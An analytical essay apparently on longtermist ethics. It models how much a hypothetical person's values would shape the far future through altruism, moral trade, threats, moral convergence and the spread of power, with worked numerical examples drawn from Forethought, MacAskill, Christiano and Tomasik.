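Ana's prospects would improve if self-interested people began spending much of their wealth on others. If *a* rose to 50%, altruistic spending would account for 91% of the value even if *k* were only 10. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* predicts that this won't happen. It argues that if researchers learn to make AI systems do what people want, people will mostly use them to increase their own consumption, which is mainly selfish. A commenter on the post suggested that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, so moral aims that can always absorb more resources would come to dominate.

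Economists can express the reader's idea with a *quasilinear* utility function:

*satisfaction = f(spending on oneself) + spending on others*

The function *f* rises quickly at first and then flattens, while each dollar spent on others adds the same amount. Suppose *f* is logarithmic, and that once a woman spends $1 million a year on herself, she values another dollar for herself as much as a dollar for others. If she has less than $1 million a year, she gives nothing. With $10 million she gives away 90%, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. If she cared a hundredth as much about others, she would keep the first $100 million but still give away 90% of $1 billion.

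Billionaires do not seem to behave like this. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income.

The $50 billion is a rough estimate. According to Forethought, people with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. The estimate assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so it can't show whether people give a larger share as they become richer. Forethought separately reports that wealth and the share people give are currently very weakly correlated, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

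The 6% may also understate billionaires' altruism, because they reinvest most of their income. Forethought thinks giving may be 20–50% of what they spend, although their consumption is hard to measure. If billionaires eventually leave their savings to charity, the argument from wealth could still be right, but if their heirs spend the savings on themselves, the argument will look much weaker.

So far, promises to give later have not been very reassuring. In 2010, some of the world's richest people signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment to donate most of their fortunes. Two philanthropy advisers wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through "looks underwhelming". They blame the difficulty of giving away very large sums rather than a lack of good intentions, although advisers stand to benefit from that explanation. Donations can also overstate what donors sacrifice. *Are billionaire philanthropists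 effective in their altruism?* points out that American tax deductions effectively subsidise gifts to causes the donors choose.

Bridgespan (2026), a nonprofit that advises donors, reports that the richest 0.1% of Americans increased their share of the country's wealth from 10.6% in 2010 to 14.4%. In 2024, the 19 richest households gained $1 trillion, about twenty times Forethought's estimate of what all the world's billionaires give in a year. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to follow the same households as they became richer and record their giving, consumption and saving separately.

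Some selfish wants have no limit, and this more basic objection would remain even with perfect data on present billionaires. Forethought gives the examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies, and someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image. Others may want larger art installations than their rivals have. Forethought adds that a want can be limited for each person but unlimited for a group. One person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they are, but if many people want this, they will never all be satisfied.

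This matters a great deal in the quasilinear model. Suppose the woman with $1 billion also collects galaxies, and a dollar spent on her collection always gives her slightly more satisfaction than a dollar spent on others. Once she has met her ordinary needs, she will spend everything else on the collection and nothing on other people. In this model, a very wealthy person's spending reveals her strongest unlimited want, which may or may not be altruistic. Even an altruistic want may be for something Ana considers worthless, such as endless temples.

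Forethought still expects people to spend a larger share of resources altruistically in the future, but does not think the argument shows that this share will be a majority. It roughly guesses that if one in a thousand people has altruistic preferences, about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences will be altruists. If this latter group ends up with nearly all the resources, divided equally among its members, and its altruists agree with Ana, *a* would be about 1%.

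### The cost of a happy universe

Mild altruism might be enough to fill the universe with happy lives if doing so takes few resources. Suppose self-interested settlers want to expand quickly, but would slightly prefer the galaxies they settle to contain happy lives. Their ships already have to carry all the knowledge needed to build an industrial economy from nothing, so adding instructions to create happy lives later might hardly slow them down. Even if the instructions made the ships one part in a million slower, after a journey of ten billion light-years they would be only 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so faster rivals could not extend their lead forever.

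Carlsmith worries about rivals with "locust-like" values, who want to consume resources and expand as fast as possible for its own sake. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which nobody who wanted to use it would do. Two groups that wanted to use galaxies could agree to stop wasting them, but locusts would have no reason to accept. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would be easier than attack in space, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20% of the value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop agents like these from competing freely, although he finds the necessary controls frightening too.

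Carrying the instructions for happy lives takes few resources, but even without locusts, the lives themselves would use resources that someone might want for something else. A collector who wants untouched galaxies, for example, would lose one. Much therefore depends on how many galaxies self-interested people would be willing to spare. If altruists hold 1% of resources and everyone else sets aside 5% of theirs for happy lives of the kind Ana values, *a* rises to about 6%. With a *k* of 100, her overlap would rise from about 0.02 to about 0.07, without anyone becoming mainly altruistic.

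## Estimating what bargaining between moral views adds or destroys

Ana's allies can offer other people something in return for sparing galaxies, rather than relying on their mild kindness. Victoria, a vegetarian, made this kind of deal when she gave more to the poor so that her friend Paul would stop eating meat. If people in the far future make many such deals, a world run mostly by people who disagree with Ana could still give her much of what she wants. But groups that can make offers can also make threats, which could leave her worse off than if nobody had bargained.

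### What a moral trade needs

People can trade even when they want opposite things. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the donations would cancel out, both would rather send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. They can still make this deal if they disagree somewhat about whose campaigners are more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original donations as worth a net $500 to their cause. They should still agree to the deal if each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

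These deals work because the parties have different priorities or can find a third cause they share. Paul could give up meat easily because he cared little about it. Pelc (2025) argues in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* that political polarisation makes such opportunities rarer. When people's views on climate, religion and vaccination all line up with their party, it is hard to find an issue that one side cares about and the other does not.

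The parties also need a baseline for measuring their gains. Ord uses what each would do without a deal, and assumes that nobody will freely accept less. But this baseline rewards people who make it worse. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Paying him would then only undo harm that the prospect of payment had caused. A fair baseline would be what he would have eaten if nobody had ever offered him money, but other people can't observe that.

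Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know what he would have been eating in five years. Factual trust, the belief that he is keeping his promise now, is easier to establish, because they can check on each other or each put money into escrow that they lose if they cheat. The paper *Counterfactual Trust* adds that if a compromise charity can only use a limited amount of money, a gift to it may free other donors to fund causes the giver dislikes.

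Pelc's model of a donation swap shows why enforcement matters. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to a shared cause, such as a public park. Each dollar is worth γ to a partisan if it goes to their own party, −γ if it goes to the other, and α if it goes to the park:

*payoff = γ × (gift to own party − gift to other party) + α × (gifts to the park)*

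If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, each person gets 0 when both fund their parties and 100 when both keep the deal. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 150 and the other person gets −50. In this model, stronger partisanship (a higher γ) doesn't change the value of an honest deal, but it increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated.

In 2024, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine a deal like this, with a charity of their choice as the shared cause. About 86% of those asked about donations to political parties said they would accept, as did 73% of those asked about pro-choice and pro-life groups. People with stronger views were less willing. Distrust of the other person was the most common specific worry, well ahead of the feeling that a deal would betray one's beliefs. The money was imaginary, so these figures show only that most people don't reject the idea.

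There are few real examples. Repledge, a website meant to match opposing donations in the 2012 US presidential election, never completed a swap. Ord suspects that legal questions stopped it, while Pelc reports that it ran out of money. Governments and charities have completed more deals. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed.

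### Two bargains over the galaxies

Suppose 99% of future power belongs to people who want to turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and value nothing beyond it. The other 1% belongs to total utilitarians, who value every galaxy equally. If each group starts with a proportional share of every galaxy, the majority has 99% of what it wants and the minority has 1%. The minority could trade its share of the Milky Way for the majority's share of all the other galaxies. The majority would then have everything it wants, and the minority would have all but one of about 20 billion galaxies. Forethought uses a similar division to show how large the gains from trade could be.

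If Ana belongs to the minority, her overlap rises from about 0.01 to almost 1, although 99% of the people in power still don't share her values. But the deal works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens far away. If the majority wanted distant galaxies to stay empty, or hated the idea of digital minds living there, the minority would have to concede much more or abandon its plans.

The prospects are worse when both groups have linear preferences. Suppose one group wants as much bliss as possible and the other as much wisdom. They could each use their own resources in their own way, or create beings that are both very blissful and very wise, a compromise Forethought calls a *hybrid good*. Say each unit of resources used for the hybrid gives each group 80% of the value of its own best use. If the groups have equal shares, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling all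 the resources without a deal, and 80% if they use everything for the hybrid.

If the bliss group has 99% of the resources, it already gets 0.99 and would fall to 0.8 if all resources went to the hybrid. It would still accept a smaller deal. If the wisdom group uses its 1% for the hybrid, the bliss group gains 0.008. The bliss group can then switch another 4% of the total resources from pure bliss to the hybrid. This loses it a fifth of their value, or 0.008, and returns it to 0.99. The wisdom group now gets 80% of the value of 5% of the resources, or 0.04, which is four times what it had but still very little.

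| Bargain | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|
| 99% want only the Milky Way, 1% want every galaxy | 0.99 to 1 | 0.01 to almost 1 |
| Both linear, equal shares, all resources mixed | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Both linear, 99 to 1, all resources mixed | 0.99 to 0.8, so it refuses | 0.01 to 0.8 |
| Both linear, 99 to 1, 5% of resources mixed | 0.99, unchanged | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The last row depends heavily on the quality of the hybrid. If the hybrid were 90% as good as each group's best use, the minority could reach 0.09, and at 99% it could reach 0.99. At 50%, the minority would gain nothing. So Ana would need to know how well one design can serve two ideals. Forethought is pessimistic about this because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. More groups make the problem harder. If a hundred groups have equal shares, each can gain nearly a hundredfold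 only if they find something nearly ideal by all hundred standards.

Groups with linear preferences may still differ in ways that let them trade. Some may prefer nearby star systems, want resources sooner, or be more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy. Forethought expects these differences to last even when technology is fully developed. But people with good AI advice may disagree less about what will happen, which would remove one common reason for trading.

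Much therefore depends on how many of Ana's competitors have linear preferences. Forethought's guess, used earlier to estimate altruists' share of resources, is that if 1 in *N* people is an altruist, about 10 in *N* people with roughly linear preferences will be altruists at the time of the bargain. Altruists should be overrepresented in that group because few people today have values that extend to the whole cosmos, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. But this overrepresentation may be limited, because reflection and great wealth could each give many other people linear preferences.

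If all altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences. If everyone starts with equal resources and the nine tenths without linear preferences sell their distant galaxies, altruists who make up a thousandth of the population end up with about 1% of resources, like the minority in the table's last two rows. If the hybrid is 80% as good, these altruists could get at most 0.04, and less if they disagreed among themselves. The guess can't apply when more than one person in ten is an altruist, since it would give altruists more than 100% of resources.

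### When similar values help and when they hurt

Groups with similar values can find it harder to bargain than groups with different ones. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want to use the same temples for incompatible purposes, and neither sees any value in worshipping both gods at once. Either of them could gain more from a bargain with Claudia, perhaps by worshipping in a way that protects a forest. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best may be in the same position as Annie and Bob.

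Pelc goes further, arguing that frictionless trade could satisfy people as fully as complete agreement would if each person cared about only one issue and no two people cared about the same one. Everyone would do what each other person wanted on that person's issue. This could work for diets and software, because one person can eat no meat and use only open-source programs. It fails for galaxies if each person wants to fill the same galaxy with something different.

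For this reason, trade is usually a second-best outcome for Ana. As Pelc points out, people with moral views would still prefer everyone to share those views, even if they could make every possible trade. Trade can bring Ana's overlap closer to 1, but people who agreed with her would act on her values without needing anything in return.

Partial agreement can be very valuable when people share a goal that each of them ranks low. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so acting alone, they would all choose the simulations. But if they all choose happy civilisations, there are a million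 galaxies of them, which each person values a thousand times as much as one galaxy of their own simulations.

This works with linear preferences, where hybrid goods do little, but it needs many people. With only 500, the shared good would be worth half as much to each person as their own simulations. It also needs a way to prevent free-riding, because each person does best by funding their own simulations while everyone else funds the happy civilisations.

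In one of Forethought's models, 1,000 people can each sign a voluntary contract to give $1 to the shared good, which takes effect only if at least 90% sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as a cent spent on themselves, so 900 signatures would give each signer $9 worth of value for $1. But each person would rather benefit without paying. If they all sign with the same probability, set so that nobody would do better by changing their own decision, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value the shared good a thousandth as much, 90% signing would give each signer $900 worth of value for $1, but the chance of success is only about 0.001%.

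Requiring everyone to sign would remove the incentive to hold back, but then one stubborn or confused person could block the deal. People might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours a government that taxes everyone to fund goods chosen by vote, although this makes some people pay for things they don't value.

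A more speculative solution is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents who make decisions in similar ways, someone who funds a widely valued good gains evidence that many others do the same, even though she can't affect them. She couldn't expect the others to pay for that good while she funded her own project, so she would have no reason to free-ride. Even a dictator would have a reason to cooperate. But this works only for people who choose acts partly for what those acts are evidence of, and who think the other agents' choices are correlated closely enough with their own.

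Whether Ana gains depends on what the shared good is. If people's private projects are worth 0.05 per unit to her and happy civilisations are worth 0.6, an agreement to build happy civilisations could raise her overlap from 0.05 to 0.6. If people instead agree to leave space as a nature reserve, which she considers worthless, her overlap falls to zero. They might also cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than nothing. Some people may prefer to cooperate on a narrower cause. A nationalist who values benefits to his nation a hundred times as much as happiness in general would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

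Forethought observes that people rarely give more when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar, as if they had set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes. If future people behave the same way, cooperation would make their moral spending achieve more but would not increase it.

### What threats could cost

A threat is an offer to refrain from doing something bad in return for a concession. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she could extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not he gives in, he may consider the world worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing, even if nobody carries out a threat.

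If people carry out threats, a small share of resources could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose 99% of resources produce good things worth 1 per unit, and 1% produce harms that weigh 100 times as much. The total is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. If the harms weigh 10 times as much as the goods, the top of MacAskill's tentative range, the total is 0.89. Estimates of how bad suffering is, which varied so much between surveys, therefore matter far more in a world with threats.

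Views that give much more weight to bad things than to good ones are the most exposed. Forethought adds views that limit how much good things can count but not how much bad things can, at least if they count the two separately. If both have equal limits, a large future might contain enough good and bad to reach both, leaving a total of zero. Even someone who weighs good and bad equally should worry if harms take far fewer resources to produce than benefits. The easygoing views described earlier, which subtract the bad from the good before applying a low upper limit, are the least exposed, unless they weigh the bad very heavily.

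Cooperation may also make a large group easier to threaten, because threatening one harm that all its members dislike would pressure them all at once. Forethought doubts that this would outweigh the members' gains from cooperating, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear the risk while gaining little.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely any of this is. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth and that there is little public writing about them, partly because wider knowledge could make them more likely. Some groups might not accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and such a system might not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, think partial moral agreement and trade are enough to put the future's expected value comfortably above 1% of the best feasible value.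 But they leave out risks of astronomical suffering, an omission they call "a big caveat".

### Power, voting and timing

Trade gives Ana a strong reason to want power spread widely. If 1% of people share her values and millions of people hold power, her allies will almost certainly have about 1% of it. If one randomly chosen person holds all the power, that person has a 1% chance of being an ally. When value rises in proportion to her allies' power, her expected overlap is 0.01 in both cases. But if trade lets her allies turn 1% of power into half of what she wants, her expected overlap is 0.5 when power is spread and still 0.01 under a single ruler. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's post explained the argument this way, and added that people who seek power probably have worse values on average. Moorhouse replied that having more groups might also produce more of what Ana considers bad.

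Spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods. A dictator who has 100 galaxies and needs only one for himself can spare 99 for a good that everyone values, but ten people who share the 100 and need one each can spare only 90. In several of Forethought's models, spending on shared goods is lowest when many people hold power but can't coordinate. Ana should therefore want both a wide spread of power and institutions that help people make and keep agreements.

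What bargaining adds or destroys also depends on the voting rule. In the bargain over the Milky Way, the majority loses nothing by letting the minority use distant galaxies as it likes. But if every decision is made by majority vote, the majority might ban digital minds everywhere simply because it dislikes them, and the minority would lose most of what it wants. The survey in which 69% of Americans supported banning sentient AI shows that such a vote is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. If only pleasure matters, that ban arguably outlaws the best experiences people can buy.

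A minority could try to trade its votes on other issues for an exemption. Small parties in parliaments already do this when they support several government bills in exchange for the policy they care about most. But Pelc found that people who had just read about vote trading in the US Congress became less willing to accept his donation deals. He had expected the comparison to make the deals seem normal. Giving every minority a veto would protect minorities better, but groups could then demand something in return for not using their vetoes.

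What each side gets from a deal also depends on what would happen without one. Suppose Ana's allies and their rivals are negotiating over 100 galaxies, and a war would destroy 50, leaving the rivals with 40 and the allies with 10. Under *Nash bargaining*, a standard model in economics, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the outcome without a deal. If both value galaxies linearly, they split the 50 galaxies saved by peace equally, so the rivals get 65 and the allies get 35. If the war would instead leave each side with 25, they would get 50 each. A group can therefore gain by preparing for a war that never happens, even though the preparations use up resources that both sides could have spent on something better.

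The date of the bargain could matter as much as its rules. Forethought points out that people who still lack ordinary comforts might get most of what they want from a deal that provides them. A family struggling to pay its rent would gladly trade a claim on a distant galaxy for a house. Once the family is a million times richer, it will already have a house and may want the galaxy for a collection. Ana's allies could therefore get far more by bargaining early, but they would have to decide what they wanted with less time to reflect. They would also need a contract that could hold until the galaxy was reached, because the family's descendants would have a strong reason to break it.

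## Combining the estimates and deciding what to do

Ana has one budget for influencing the future, so she must combine the separate estimates into a single figure for her value overlap and then ask how wrong it could be. That figure depends heavily on where reflection leads people. Forethought considers three scenarios, all with good conditions for reflection. With *no convergence*, almost nobody comes to share a moral view with anyone who started from different preferences. With *human convergence*, humans generally end up agreeing with each other, but not with aliens or AIs. With *broad convergence*, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs reach the same view and want to act on it.

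### One estimate from three scenarios

Suppose Ana's credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) is 0.4 in no convergence and 0.3 in each of the others. She then needs an overlap for each scenario. With no convergence, she can rely only on the few people who happen to share her aims, and she chooses 0.001, the bottom of the range that Christiano thought likely. With human convergence she chooses 0.1, his main guess, because shared human preferences may be too vague to settle what to do with a galaxy, and AIs with other aims may hold some of the power. With broad convergence she chooses 0.5. Her mean overlap is:

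*0.4 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0004 + 0.03 + 0.15 ≈ 0.18*

Broad convergence accounts for 83% of this total, human convergence 17%, and no convergence 0.2%. The mean is higher than the overlap she will probably see, because the model gives a 70% chance that the overlap is 0.1 or less. All six inputs are guesses, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which of them matter. The table changes one input at a time. When the credence in broad convergence changes, the other two credences keep their ratio of four to three.

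| Input | Range tried | Ana's mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in broad convergence | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Overlap with broad convergence | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Overlap with human convergence | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Overlap with no convergence | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.18 throughout |

The range in the last row is too narrow, which makes it look as if Ana can ignore the scenario in which nobody converges. People who never agree can still trade, and they can also threaten each other. Her overlap in that scenario might be 0.5 if trade goes well and −0.5 if people carry out threats. Her mean would then be anywhere from 0.38 to −0.02, a wider range than any in the table. The mean reaches zero when the overlap with no convergence is about −0.45.

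The most important questions are therefore whether reflection brings people together and how groups that never agree will treat each other. The two-year study of reflection in six communities would help answer the first. Suppose Ana thinks the probability that the gaps between communities would keep shrinking until the end of the study is 0.6 if either kind of convergence is real, and 0.2 if neither is. If the gaps do keep shrinking, her mean rises to about 0.25. If they level off, it falls to about 0.13.

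The study would move the estimate only this far partly because all its participants are human. It could provide evidence against the hypothesis of no convergence, but it couldn't distinguish human convergence from broad convergence, and Ana's overlap differs fivefold between those two. To distinguish them, researchers would also have to study reasoners with very different origins. AI systems might be suitable, but only if their training had not already taught them human moral views.

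Ana should also ask where her credence of 0.3 in broad convergence came from. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, discusses the argument that, because philosophy is so difficult, nobody should put the chance of convergence below 1%. It argues that a credence deserves little trust if the only reason for it is that a lower one would seem overconfident. It is more favorable to admitting that we have no idea and investing heavily both in survival and in making a surviving future better. If Ana lowered her credence to 1%, her mean would be about 0.05, and nearly nine tenths of it would come from human convergence.

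### The published guess

MacAskill has published a similar figure and revised it twice. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. According to Forethought, he then moved closer to 10% because of arguments about convergence and trade, and came down to 5–10% after further analysis.

MacAskill measures against the best feasible future, which is usually better than the future Ana's own values would produce. To compare the two figures, she has to multiply her overlap by the share of the best feasible value that a future guided by her values would achieve. If that share is a half, her 0.18 becomes 0.09, which is within MacAskill's range. This agreement is not independent support for either figure, since a slightly different credence would have put hers outside that range.

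The figures can also differ because they rest on different moral views. An easygoing person who would be content with any free and happy society might have an overlap of 0.8. MacAskill could accept that figure and still put the same future at 5%, if the best feasible future on the correct moral view is far better than anything she imagines.

His estimate rose about tenfold because he considered new arguments, without any new measurement of what people value. Someone who found the arguments about threats equally persuasive might move just as far in the other direction. Ana should therefore treat 0.18 as uncertain by at least a factor of ten and prefer policies that would still make sense at 0.02.

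### When Ana doubts her own standard

So far Ana has used her own values as the standard, but she isn't sure of them. Suppose she has 60% confidence in an easygoing view, on which the future others would make is worth 0.8 of her ideal, and 40% in total utilitarianism, on which it is worth 0.01. Averaging the two gives about 0.48, but this treats the ideal future as equally valuable on both views. Total utilitarians care about every galaxy, so she might decide that a thousand times as much is at stake if they are right. Weighting the average by those stakes lowers her overlap to about 0.01.

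Neither view provides an exchange rate between them. The problem can arise even for a single moral theory. For example, *Should we expect moral convergence?* considers the suggestion that utilitarianism matters thousands or millions of times more if moral realism is true than if it is false. If Ana can't justify an exchange rate, she does better to keep the two overlaps separate and look for policies that help on both views.

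Trade is one such policy. In the bargain over the Milky Way, people with easily satisfied values got almost everything they wanted from one galaxy in 20 billion. Someone who is undecided between the two views should welcome this result. Forethought recommends giving people with easily satisfied views the small share of resources they need, and trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires sacrifices, because threats would make outcomes worse according to most of the moral views it considers.

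Uncertainty also makes power less attractive. According to *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. Suppose Ana took control of the future and locked in her current values, which captured a tenth of what she would want on reflection. She would get 0.1, less than the 0.18 she expects if she leaves the future to others. She could avoid this loss by reflecting first, but she would have to trust herself, and whoever helped her gain control, to do so.

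*Considerations for growing the pie* (Stein-Perlman, 2026), a short online post, applies the same caution to helping one's friends gain power. It advises treating them as well-meaning equals who may keep disagreeing about important things, because assuming they will use power perfectly is optimistic. If Ana's friends would use resources only twice as well as strangers by her reflective standard, moving resources to them is worth far less than she would estimate if she treated them as perfect allies.

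The post also quotes Christiano, who is strongly inclined to give some weight to other people's preferences where they would still differ from his own after reflection. This doesn't depend on uncertainty, since it would apply even if he were sure of his own values. Suppose Ana gets 0.18 of her ideal from the others' future, and they get 0.18 of theirs from hers. If she gives their preferences a quarter of the weight, their future scores 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.39, while hers scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.18, or about 0.80. Her overlap, the ratio of the two scores, rises from 0.18 to about 0.48.

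This calculation changes Ana's standard but assumes the same behavior from future people. Whether the change is right depends on what she thinks she owes to people who disagree with her. The new standard also gives no weight to farm animals' interests unless she adds them separately, because nobody asks what the animals would prefer on reflection.

### Acting as if convergence is broad

Forethought thinks that someone who expects other people to waste most of the future should act much more on the assumption that convergence is broad, rather than conclude that she should gain as much power as possible. The main reason is that her best actions would achieve more if convergence is broad.

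Its example is the person with a billionth of all power in a world without convergence, where the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of her ideal. She might increase her share a hundredfold by devoting her life to gaining power. The future would then be worth a millionth of her ideal, a gain of about one part in a million.

Suppose that convergence is broad, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of its possible value. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. She can match the gain from seeking power by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000, or by raising the value of a surviving future by slightly more than a millionth of its maximum. Forethought thinks that a person who devotes her life to the problem can achieve more than either of these.

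The example probably overstates what she would gain from power. At the start, her one-billionth share of power accounts for only a tenth of the future's value to her. The rest comes from other people's actions, perhaps including trades with her. If the value from others stays the same as her power grows, the future ends up worth about a ten-millionth of her ideal rather than a millionth. Seeking power would then achieve about a tenth as much as in Forethought's example, which strengthens Forethought's conclusion.

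It is harder to say whether one person can raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000. If ten thousand people could together reduce the risk by ten percentage points over their careers, each would contribute that much on average. If they could reduce it by only one point, each would contribute a tenth as much, which would match the corrected target but fall short of the original.

Ana doesn't need to assume broad convergence to reach the same conclusion. With her mean overlap of 0.18, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds about 1.8 millionths of her ideal. Raising her power from a billionth to a ten-millionth adds at most about 0.1 millionths, so survival work achieves about eighteen times as much. If she were certain that nobody would converge and that her overlap was 0.001, gaining power would instead achieve about ten times as much as survival work.

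The argument is much weaker for people who are already powerful. Suppose a head of government or the owner of a leading technology company holds one ten-thousandth of all power. A hundredfold increase would give them 1%, and might add 0.01 to the value of the future by their own standard. With broad convergence and a surviving future worth 10%, they would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points to add as much value, which few people could do. Comparing the stakes therefore gives the people who could most easily take control the least reason not to. The case against their doing so has to rest on the risk that they are wrong and on what they owe to others.

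Forethought offers a second reason, which it calls much more debatable. MacAskill expects to care more about what happens if convergence is broad, because he thinks he would then probably have strong preferences about the whole cosmos. With no convergence, he thinks his reflective preferences would probably be closer to common sense. If Ana felt the same way, and counted everything at stake under broad convergence ten times as heavily, her weighted overlap would rise from 0.18 to about 0.41. The extra weight would reflect what matters to her, and isn't evidence that people will converge. If her preferences without convergence would be close to common sense, ordinary good futures might also satisfy them. In that case, an overlap of 0.001 for that scenario would be far too low.

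Acting as if convergence is broad could also lead Ana to neglect safeguards that matter if convergence fails. Forethought found that surprisingly many readers of its drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering and pursuing what is truly valuable. Without convergence, a dictator would probably leave her with almost nothing, while a wide spread of power would let her allies trade. And if threats could push the future's value far below zero, reducing their probability by one in 100,000 could be worth as much as raising the chance of survival by the same amount. The argument from stakes is therefore a poor reason to stop preparing for permanent disagreement, and works best as a reason not to seek personal power.

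### Spreading values or enlarging what everyone can achieve

Ana could also try to persuade more people to share her values. The reading list in *Moral advocacy*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), includes Tomasik's case for spreading values, published in April 2013, and Christiano's case against it, published two months later.

Tomasik considered a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with *utilitronium*, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people think this would be pointless. In Tomasik's model, the value of the future to the utilitarian is the probability that humans colonise space multiplied by the share of resources that supporters of utilitronium control. A 1% increase in either factor raises that value by 1%, so she should work on whichever factor she can raise by the larger percentage.

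Tomasik guessed that an organisation with several million dollars would be lucky to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of supporters by 1% to 10%. This advantage depends on the view being rare. If it has 5,000 supporters, 50 recruits are an increase of 1%. If it has 50 million, the same organisation might recruit 50,000 people, an increase of only 0.1%. Tomasik used utilitronium only as an illustration, since he is more concerned about suffering than about creating happiness. He thought the argument also applied to people who want more knowledge, more life or more religious converts.

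The result changes if the utilitarian sees value in what everyone else would do, because survival preserves that value but advocacy adds nothing to it. Tomasik included this value in his model but guessed that it was very small. The table shows how much it matters to Ana if her allies hold 1% of resources. The last column gives the ratio of the percentage increase in allies to the percentage increase in the chance of survival at which the two kinds of work are equally good.

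| Value to Ana of each unit others control | Her overlap | Advantage that advocacy needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 101 |

Tomasik's guesses give advocacy an advantage of 10 to 100, so it wins in the first two rows, probably wins in the third, and loses in the last. But this holds only if the recruits' influence lasts until people decide how to use the galaxies. Christiano has guessed that convincing another 10% of the world to share his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. With an overlap of 0.1, a lasting change would nearly double the value, to 0.19. So he must expect either that about 99% of the effect will disappear or that many of these people would reach his values without help. If Tomasik's estimates need a similar discount, advocacy at best roughly ties in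 the first row and loses in the others.

Christiano also raises a more basic objection in *Against moral advocacy*. Tobias Baumann of the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises it as the claim that advocacy is often zero-sum, because if one group spreads its values, other groups will spread opposing ones and their efforts will cancel out.

Suppose ten groups each control a tenth of all resources and see no value in what the others want. Each can spend its budget on raising the chance of survival by 1%, or on winning 1% of all resources from the other groups. Winning resources raises a group's share from 0.10 to 0.11, which makes the future 10% better by its own standard, so each group prefers to compete whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if all ten compete, the gains cancel and nobody is better off, whereas if all ten work on survival, each gains about 10%.

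The dilemma is less serious when groups' values overlap more. Suppose each group values a unit of resources that the others control at 0.9, giving it an overlap of 0.91. Winning another 1% of resources then makes the future only about 0.1% better by its standard, while survival work makes it 1% better. In this example, competing is no longer more attractive than survival work once overlap exceeds about 0.53. Groups that expect low overlap have the most reason to compete, but they also waste the most if every group competes.

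Tomasik later added a note to his essay, saying that he had first resisted Christiano's arguments but had come to find the strategic case for compromise more persuasive than he had realised. He now disagreed with the essay insofar as it encouraged people to defect in such dilemmas. He still thought that people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about, but that purely self-promotional advocacy wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

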